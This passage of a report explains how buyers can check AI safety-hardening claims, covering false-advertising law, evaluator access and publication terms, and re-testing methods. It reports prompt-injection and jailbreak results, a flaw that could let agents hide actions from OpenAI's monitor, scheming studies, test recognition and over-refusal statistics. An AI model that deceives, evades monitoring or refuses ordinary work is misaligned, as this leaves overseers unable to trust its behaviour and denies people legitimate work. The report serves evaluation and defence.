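The American laws mostly don't cover vendors either. Illinois counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies". This prevents a developer from avoiding the threshold by building each model on the last one, but it leaves unclear whether a vendor that retrains another company's enormous model has trained a frontier model. If it has, it must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whatever the vendor's size. The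 audit requirement applies only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and Alice has about $100 million. But the Act includes affiliates' revenue, so a vendor that belongs to Cisco would easily exceed that amount. The uncertainty about retraining doesn't affect the model Enkrypt AI retrained, because its original training run was about 140 times too small to meet the threshold.

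Under AB 1405, a company that helped build or run a customer's system can't conduct a covered audit of that work. Alice could harden a bank's model and publish a score for it, but from 2029 it couldn't audit the same work to show that the bank complies with California law.

### The law on false claims

US federal law bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. The FTC expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If the company mentions a particular level of proof, it must have at least that much. A vendor that advertises a 41-point gain should therefore have measured that gain in a sound test before advertising it.

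Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text. According to the FTC, Workado promised a tool for many kinds of writing, but its model was trained to classify only academic work. A hardening vendor would make much the same mistake if it tested a model on short English emails and advertised resistance to prompt injection in general.

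Under the resulting order, Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence.

The case against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, is closer to security testing. The company claimed that its software had no racial or gender bias and that nobody could fool it with a photo or video. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for either claim. Its order requires competent and reliable testing before the company makes such claims again. Qualified people must carry out and evaluate the tests objectively, using methods that experts accept as accurate, and the company must document the tests.

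Both orders bind only the companies they name. Neither company paid a fine, but breaking an order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. The FTC brought the cases under chairs from different parties, so its interest in accuracy claims doesn't seem to depend on who runs it. Neither order requires an outside tester, so a vendor could meet the standard by having its own staff test objectively, and the conflicts of interest would remain.

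Texas went slightly further with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate", or rate of serious invented statements, of less than 1 in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty. For five years, it must either explain what any advertised measure means and how it calculated the figure, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings.

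The Pieces case is the closest precedent for a hardening vendor, because Pieces sold to organisations and advertised a very low failure rate that its customers couldn't easily check. Similar terms would require Alice to explain what its "points" measure and Hirundo to describe the attacks behind its 90.8%. No regulator appears to have brought such a case against a hardening vendor. A vague claim such as "more resilient" would also be harder to challenge than a number.

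A buyer can't sue under the federal ban, so it should put the vendor's claim into the contract, along with the test conditions and a refund if the model fails an agreed re-test. Buyers in the EU also get some help from a 2006 directive that protects businesses from misleading advertising. Courts and authorities can order an advertiser to prove a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the advertiser fails to prove it.

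### Standards that are not law

Vendors may also cite certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, including competent auditors and safeguards for impartiality. A certificate can show, for example, that a vendor has a process for recording failed tests. It doesn't show that a particular hardened model resists attacks, because the auditor examined the vendor's management and not the model.

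The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that includes Britain's AI Security Institute, issued guidance on evaluations in 2026. This advice from public experts does not bind vendors or the network's members.

Other rules can give both documents some legal force. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. A buyer can get the same effect sooner by naming a standard in its contract. The contract should also specify the attacks and the grader, because a management standard does not.

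## Getting the access and the right to publish

A contract can name the attacks and the grader, but the tester also needs enough access to run the test and permission to report the result. The vendor normally controls both. EU regulators can demand access to some models, but a bank or an insurer has to negotiate for it, preferably before agreeing to buy, when it has more leverage.

### What each kind of access reveals

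At a minimum, a tester can use the public interface to send prompts and read answers as any customer would. In the invented example, that would be enough to check whether the insurer's product fails on about 12 of the 300 attack prompts, but not why. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on the number of requests can leave a tester with too few answers for a reliable result.

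Access to the model without its guardrail helps a tester measure how much the retraining and the guardrail each contribute. Suppose the vendor's hardened model failed on 12 prompts when tested behind a guardrail, but fails on 110 with the guardrail off. If the original model failed on 135, retraining prevented only 25 failures and the guardrail stopped the other 98. An insurer that planned to use its own guardrail would be paying for the retraining, which prevented far fewer failures than the vendor's guardrail did.

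Some testers also see the reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. For example, an agent might be given a letter containing a hidden instruction to pay a fraudster, and not pay. The trace may show that the agent noticed the instruction and ignored it, or that it never opened the letter, in which case the result is no evidence of resistance. The trace may also show that the model suspected a test. But a trace isn't a full record of how a model reached its answer, so a trace that looks innocent doesn't rule out a bad reason.

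Slightly deeper access reveals the probability that the model assigns to each next piece of text. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_t p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

If a model answers a certain prompt with a customer's account number one time in a thousand, a tester who asks 300 times has a 74% chance of never seeing the number ($0.999^{300}$). A tester who can see the model's output probabilities can calculate the risk without waiting for the number to appear, but only for the exact wordings they think to check.

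A tester with the weights can examine the model's internal activity and train the model further. Checking Hirundo's claim that its edits are permanent would require this kind of access. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which access to internal activity gave more robust results than prompting alone. A vendor that edits an open-weight model often delivers the weights, so the buyer may already have this access, but buyers of a guardrail or a closed model usually don't.

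If the vendor kept logs of its training and test runs, they would show how many versions it tried and which awkward test items it deleted.

Staff can tell a tester which attacks nearly worked and which records to ask for, but their opinions are poor measurements. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, which estimated a doubling, considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

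### Access levels and assurance levels

Charnock and colleagues group these kinds of access into three levels. At AL1, a tester can send prompts and learns very little about how the developer built the model. At AL2, the tester also sees some internals, such as the probabilities, and gets substantial information, which might cover the training data, the safeguards and the developer's own test results. At AL3, the tester gets comprehensive information and has full access to the model, including the ability to retrain it.

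Testing time matters separately from access, because a tester with excellent access and three days may find less than one with modest access and a month. Evaluators have had anything from no access before release to more than 20 business days. Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people, got less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

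The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates to an existing model, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 where, for example, the decision to deploy a model depends on the result. Most hardened models would then get AL1, since their general capabilities barely change. But AL1 is too low, because the buyer is paying for a change in safety. The levels also combine access to the model with information about it, so both rise together. A buyer of a hardened open-weight model may have AL3 access to the model but only AL1 information about its training.

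Even full access doesn't guarantee a sound conclusion, because the company may have shown the auditor only part of the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels are meant for large developers, but the same reasoning applies to a hardening vendor.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
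|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | a particular system has certain properties, if the company's information is accurate | yes, at the peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | the company's claims and wider practices hold up against more of its internal evidence | a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | the same, across more of the company and with fewer assumptions, but without ruling out serious deception | no |
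| AAL-4 | the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | no |

### Did the vendor train on the test?

AL1 isn't enough to determine whether the test items were in the training data. A model that does much better on a well-known test than on a new one may have been trained on the well-known test, or the new test may be harder.

With the probabilities available at AL2, a tester can look for signs that a model was trained on a public test. If the order of the items in the published file is arbitrary, a model that wasn't trained on the file should be no more likely to favor that order than any other. The tester calculates the probability of the whole file in its published order and in 99 random orders. The published order would rank first by chance only one time in 100. This method can produce good evidence that a model was trained on the file, but it can't clear a vendor,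 which might have trained on the items separately or reworded them.

AL3 information should include the training data, so the tester can search it for copies and close paraphrases. The search covers only the files the vendor hands over. In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor would probably take the vendor's word that those files are complete. An AAL-2 auditor could compare them with training logs, invoices for data and the engineers' accounts. Only an AAL-4 audit would rule out a deliberate omission, and nobody can do one yet. The best available option is therefore AL3 information checked in an AAL-2 audit.

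Simulated workplaces like Alice's make the question harder. If a program builds each scenario from templates, the model may have been trained on the same trick hundreds of times with different names and amounts, even if no test item matches a training item. To check for this, the tester would need to see the program. Writing new attacks after the training has finished will often be less work, because then nobody has to search the data.

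### Deep access and a short public summary

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher at OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

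With this extensive access, the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't disclose what it had redacted. They had agreed to these terms and explained that the pilot wasn't meant to give full public transparency, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*.

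OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, so the only evidence readers have for them is OpenAI's own statement. A buyer will be in the same position if its tester's contract ends before the vendor fixes what the tester found.

METR has worked under different publication terms elsewhere. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the raw reasoning traces and a version of the model without some of its safeguards, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But reviewers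 who know about a veto may write more cautiously from the start, and a statement about redactions would not reveal that.

The report on the Hugging Face break-in, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), had a better arrangement. Its first page states that OpenAI made no redactions important to the report's conclusions, except those the report points out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most capable internal models, has a similar statement. Readers can learn from one such sentence whether the missing material could change the conclusions.

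Lack of time was a bigger problem for that investigation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the three researchers had six days at OpenAI, over three visits, and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

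### METR at Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time people worked on the study, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But METR was allowed to disclose that this had happened. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see where they have to rely on METR's judgment.

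They have to rely on it heavily because the estimate is very uncertain. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Anthropic's benchmark index gives 1.9, but the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The withheld evidence presumably influenced METR's choice of about 2, and outsiders can't judge whether it should have.

METR could publish conclusions that Anthropic might not like. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

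Anthropic co-founder McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, ETV Bharat reports. This is a serious argument when the evidence is about how to build more powerful AI. But Cotra (2026), one of the Hugging Face investigators, argues in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that the field can't develop safety standards from opaque judgments. Nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so other researchers need the evidence to test an evaluator's reasoning.

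A hardening vendor can't use McCandlish's argument to withhold much beyond its attacks.

On 15 October Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. The six METR employees there now have company hardware and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without approval. Anthropic can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR can describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. UA.News reports in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

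METR is so far the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic has two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Anthropic's outside evaluators therefore differ greatly in how freely they can criticise it.

METR's November study doesn't show how the new terms work, because it began before them and McCandlish describes it as separate. A good test will be whether Anthropic accepts publication of commercially sensitive evidence that falls outside the agreed categories.

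Security specialists disagreed about how much six people can do. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said the six would spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents, and some material would inevitably go unreviewed. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both can be right, because six people can find serious faults and still be unable to show that the parts they didn't examine are sound.

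### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. The newsletter thezvi quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | Scope | Length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | four months, with a team of six | selected models and training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | two reports, with confidential evidence redacted |
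| METR | misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI gave no length | model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | selected models, tests and results, safety documents, approved researchers | nothing public about models used only inside OpenAI |
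| Goodfire | monitoring and debugging of training runs by analysing the model's internals | OpenAI gave no length | "deep access" to internal models and systems | some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than assessment, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. Such work may well make the models safer, but outsiders shouldn't treat it as a check on OpenAI.

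METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope.

Apollo disclosed its terms in the most detail, and some are worth copying. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. That protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also lets OpenAI withhold true information that only its staff know. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

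### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

In September, after Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Critics say the November agreements fall well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If someone outside the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

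Control over interviews can change what an assessor finds. Imagine a company with 40 engineers, three of whom know about a serious fault. An assessor who interviews 15 of them at random will meet at least one of the three with probability

$$1-\frac{\binom{37}{15}}{\binom{40}{15}}\approx 77\%.$$

If the company chooses the 15, the probability could be zero.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, wrote that assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

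ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, according to OpenAI's announcement, the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord. They probably do, since the Accord commits OpenAI to so little. They don't meet Altman's pledge on any ordinary reading, because an employee wouldn't normally need permission to talk to a colleague. They could still be a reasonable first phase, and the terms of the next phase should show whether OpenAI intended them as one.

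AI companies have reason to be cautious about giving evaluators access. Reuters reports that they fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, and METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who visits several companies can unintentionally carry know-how between them. Hackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and, in May, tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a system METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but considered both incidents near misses.

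Companies can limit the risk of leaks with supervised devices, temporary accounts and reading rooms, as OpenAI partly did in the summer pilot. That risk is a much weaker reason to restrict assessors to a list of approved interviewees, because the list mainly limits what they can find out.

The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers made the critics more suspicious. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, says OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details or written reasons (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Mikita Balesni says he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and denies leaking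 intellectual property.

OpenAI says its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the three researchers described in their open letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reports that the company denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and that, in the same statement, it promised to embed outside assessors. OpenAI hasn't published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Written rules on what employees may tell an assessor would make such disputes less likely. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues is a simple example.

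### Terms to insist on

A buyer can't get employee-level access to a vendor for the price of one hardened model, and seldom needs it. It can insist on publication terms at least as good as the best ones above. The central clause might read:

> The tester may publish its findings, including unfavourable ones, without the vendor's approval. The vendor has ten working days to correct factual errors and request redactions, which may cover only customer data, working attacks and listed trade secrets. The report will mark every redaction with its category and whether it affects a conclusion. If the vendor does not reply in time, the tester may publish.

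Letting the vendor correct factual errors is fair and makes the report better. Brundage and colleagues recommend it too, as long as the company can't influence the conclusions. They also suggest giving the full report to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and a redacted version to the public. A buyer who paid for the test should also receive the full report, except perhaps for working attacks, which the tester can describe by type.

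A publication deadline prevents the vendor from delaying a bad report until it no longer matters. METR published its Anthropic study a week after finishing the work, but the summary of the OpenAI pilot took more than ten weeks, long enough for a vendor to release a new version of its model. The contract should also guarantee the tester a minimum period of access, name the staff the tester can interview without a chaperone, and include payment for a second visit to check the fixes.

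For the report itself, the buyer can borrow from STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in 2025. They designed it for developers' tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but most of it suits a hardening test. It asks the tester to explain:

- what the test measures and how that relates to the threat;
- who wrote the items and how the grading worked;
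- which version of the model the tester used, and how hard it tried to make the model perform;
- the results, with their uncertainty, and a baseline for comparison;
- how the tester got from the results to its conclusion.

STREAM deals with dangerous abilities, so the buyer has to add a measure of usefulness, such as the share of ordinary insurance claims the hardened model refuses to process.

Finally, the report should list what the tester didn't examine. Jurkovic and colleagues did this in two sentences at the top of their review, where they explained that they had read only Anthropic's risk report and that their work was relatively lightweight. The insurer's tester could write:

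> We did not test the insurer's own tools, non-English attacks, or the model without its guardrail. The vendor told us that its training data contained none of our attacks, but we did not check this.

The vendor is unlikely to include a paragraph like that in its advertising, so the contract should require anyone who quotes the score to publish the list with it.

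## Re-testing the hardened model

Once the insurer's tester has access and permission to publish, they can work through the doubts about the vendor's 4% failure rate one at a time.

### Run both models under the same settings

The tester should start by reproducing a result that the vendor or the original developer has already published. If the numbers don't match, the tester has probably set something up differently, and later results will be hard to interpret. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, reproduced the developer's own score on a public science test to rule out configuration errors when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model (CAISI, 2026). Small differences in setup can affect scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another open-weight Chinese model, reports that mathematics scores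 were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies.

The tester then gives the original and hardened models the same instructions, tools, length limits, number of attempts and grader, so that only the weights differ. If a vendor instead tested the original model with default settings and the hardened one with carefully written instructions, the buyer might pay for retraining when better instructions would have been enough. The tester can check for this by also running the original model with the vendor's instructions. If it fails almost as rarely as the hardened model, most of the improvement came from the instructions.

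Identical settings can still favour one model. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external filters relaxed. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic gave every model its tools through a text format built for Claude. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of transcripts, almost certainly for that reason. Typically the model wrote that it was using a tool and then stopped. An agent that can't use its tools can't carry out an attacker's instructions, so a tester who doesn't read the transcripts may mistake tool failures for safe behaviour.

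### Use attacks that the vendor did not write

The next step needs a held-out test set, meaning items the vendor has never seen. The tester can write it from real claims letters, with the personal details removed, after the vendor delivers the final version.

The re-test should run both the original and the hardened model on the vendor's attacks and on new ones. Suppose the original model fails on 45% of each set, while the hardened model fails on 4% of the vendor's attacks and 18% of the new ones. The new attacks are no harder for the original model, so the hardened model has probably learned something specific to the vendor's attacks. If the original model had failed on 70% of the new attacks, the new set would be harder in general, and the hardened model's 18% failure rate would be less worrying.

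How far DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared to trail American models depended on the tests used. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model was roughly as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's suite it performed like one released eight months earlier. The table compares it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on five of CAISI's tests.

| Test | Availability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
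|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | public | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | public | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | public | 32%, estimated from a subset | 46% |
| PortBench (software) | private | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | limited to a few outsiders | 46% | 63% |

In software, DeepSeek's model trails by 5 points on the public test and by 16 on the private one. Training on leaked test items could produce that pattern. But the model also trailed by 14 points on the public hacking puzzles, so it may just be worse at some kinds of task.

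CAISI has a stake in the results too. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and in CAISI's September 2025 announcement of an earlier DeepSeek study, the commerce secretary said "American AI dominates". CAISI committed to its benchmarks for V4 Pro in advance, which left less room for politics to influence the choice.

Buyers of guardrails have a similar problem with public rankings. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), who are not guardrail vendors, point out in *BELLS-O* that one index of 24 systems comes from a guardrail vendor whose own products top most of its categories. They compared 33 filters from 17 developers, including general-purpose models told to act as filters, on test sets they had largely built themselves.

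An earlier study from the same project, run by the French research centre CeSIA, found a weakness that a test of known jailbreaks would have missed. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested filters on undisguised harmful questions. Protect AI's LLM Guard caught none of them in nine of eleven categories and 3.3% in the other two, although it did well on some sophisticated jailbreaks. Meta's Prompt Guard caught at most 20% in any category. The test is partly unfair to Prompt Guard, which Meta built to recognise attacks, not harmful subjects. But a buyer who saw only its jailbreak results could easily assume that it recognised both.

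In that study, general-purpose models beat every specialised filter. In the 2026 comparison, the best specialised filters caught 93–96% of harmful content, about the same as the best general models, and the typical specialised filter was five times faster. General models still did better on most of the jailbreak tests, while two specialised detectors did best on prompt injection. Because the studies used different test items, comparing their results doesn't show how much the products improved in between.

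Someone also has to check the test items. In July 2026 OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, to be broken. Suppose 90 of the insurer's 300 attacks are in attachments that the agent never opens, so no model can fail them. On the 210 working attacks, the hardened model fails 5.7% (12/210) instead of 4%, and the original model fails 64% instead of 45%. The tester can find such items by running every attack against a deliberately undefended model and reading the ones that never succeed. The tester should also read the items that every model fails, because the scoring rule may be wrong.

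### Let the attacker adapt

Real attackers keep trying when an old trick fails. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the defence, studies each failure and changes the next attempt. Outsiders have used adaptive tests to break defences that their makers reported as nearly perfect. If the tester skips this step, the report will give a reassuring figure that covers only known attacks.

Replaying old attacks can also make a comparison unfair. For one test in the exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) replayed conversations that its red-teamers had developed against particular OpenAI models. The Claude models did better than o3, which OpenAI considered unsurprising because the conversations targeted its own models. A hardened model gets the same advantage if the tester replays attacks developed against the original. The advantage isn't guaranteed, though. In another test, OpenAI ran 13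 deception scenarios 100 times each. It had developed most of them against its own smaller models, but the two companies' models did about equally well.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with both fixed and adaptive attacks, which it hid in the emails, calendar events and documents of a simulated office. The fixed attacks came from a pool of 31 public ones. For each model, CAISI selected the strongest attacks using one set of scenarios and measured them on another, so that chance successes during selection didn't inflate the results. The public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. The adaptive test covered only one malicious task, delivered in one way.

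The earlier DeepSeek study found a much wider gap. On average, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. CAISI's announcement doesn't give the rates behind that ratio, so the ratio has the same weakness as a vendor's relative reduction. CAISI did give rates for jailbreaking. With a common technique, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

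Results can also depend on the attacker. Anthropic used an automated agent to probe models in situations based on 250 prepared prompts, and o3 often did as well as Claude or better. When a second agent chose its own line of attack, o3 had no advantage over the Claude 4 models.

The contract should state how much time and how many attempts the testers get, because a tester who stops after an hour will probably find little. The insurer might pay two specialists to attack the model for ten working days, allow them 5,000 attempts and give them a full description of the defence. Their report should include the success rate after, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. If the rate is still rising at the end of the test, a more patient attacker would probably succeed more often.

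### Measure what the hardening cost

The tester should also give both models ordinary work and harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. An insurer could use a claim about arson, a question about cover after an overdose, and a customer's letter that asks staff to ignore an earlier message. Without this step, the only sign of over-refusal will be the same refusal repeated throughout the transcripts.

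Re-testing with only easy harmless requests isn't enough. The 300 harmless prompts that Waibl and colleagues used for content moderation are deliberately unambiguous, so a filter that rarely flags them might still block a claim about poisoning. Even so, NVIDIA's NeMo filter wrongly flagged about 19% of harmless prompts in the 2025 study, with a margin of error of 14 points, compared with 1.5% for GPT-4.

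OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests gave opposite impressions of whose models refuse too much. In Anthropic's simulations of extreme situations, o3 refused inappropriately in about 4% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 4 in less than 1%. In one simulation, o3 wouldn't even review a requirements document for a security team. When OpenAI asked factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70%, and o3 declined far fewer. Both results can be true because the tests measured different kinds of refusal, so an insurer needs to test the model with harmless requests from its own work.

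Lost ability can even make a model look more secure. OpenAI noticed that the Claude models sometimes resisted attacks in languages with little training data, such as Guarani, apparently because they didn't understand the language. If hardening made a model worse at reading Spanish, fewer Spanish attacks might succeed. The insurer would discover the reason only by also testing the model on ordinary Spanish claims.

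### Check the grader against people

The tester should randomly sample answers from both models, including ones the grader passed, remove the models' names, and have at least two people judge the answers.

OpenAI tested jailbreaks on Claude models and its own o3 and o4-mini reasoning models, using 60 forbidden questions in about 20 versions each. Its automatic grader scored the Claude models slightly lower, but after reading many of the apparent failures, OpenAI concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors. In one example, a landlord asked for a professional way to turn away families and disabled people. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which declined and then listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants, but failed Opus 4, which gave similar lawful advice without declining first.

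A hardening vendor could benefit from the same error, because safety training often teaches a model to refuse in set phrases that a grader easily recognises. The warning sign is that people overturn the grader's decisions more often for one model than for the other. Statistical corrections can help if the labelled sample is large enough.

Hiding the models' names from the grader is useful too. Anthropic did this, but its grader was also a Claude model and might have preferred answers in Claude's style. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Britain's AI Security Institute calibrates its graders with scores from human experts, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

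### Test the whole system

Finally, the tester connects the hardened model to a copy of the insurer's system, with its instructions, guardrail, tools and invented customer records, and repeats the main tests, because a good score in a chat window may not carry over. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that required building attacks on software step by step with tools. The tools may not fully explain the difference, because those ten tasks didn't state a malicious purpose. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American institutes later found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, also helped with such work.

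If a tester skips this step, the report may contain an excellent score even though the transcripts show no tool calls. A contract that only cites the International Network guidance wouldn't prevent this, because the guidance doesn't cover agent tests or adversarial safeguard tests. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises more relevant advice from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which recommends testing in realistic environments and measuring how a system reached an outcome as well as the outcome itself. For example, an agent that follows a fraudster's instructions and starts a payment has failed, even if the bank blocks the payment and no money is lost.

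### Check whether the model recognised the test

Even a re-test that includes all these steps can give a false result if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research faced this problem when they tried to reduce scheming, in which a model pretends to follow its instructions while pursuing another aim. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), they trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. They then counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task.

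The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The tests covered more than 180 simulated environments, which different researchers had built separately from the training environments. OpenAI led most of the training and Apollo led the evaluations, which was better than OpenAI grading itself. But it wasn't a third-party evaluation, because Apollo also built training environments and both teams had access to the training and test data.

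The training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2% on conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, a relative reduction of about 55%, compared with 97% for o3 in the simulations. OpenAI used a different method for the conversations, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and it doesn't fully understand why the reductions differ. One possible reason is that the trained models mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning and decreased when they added them.

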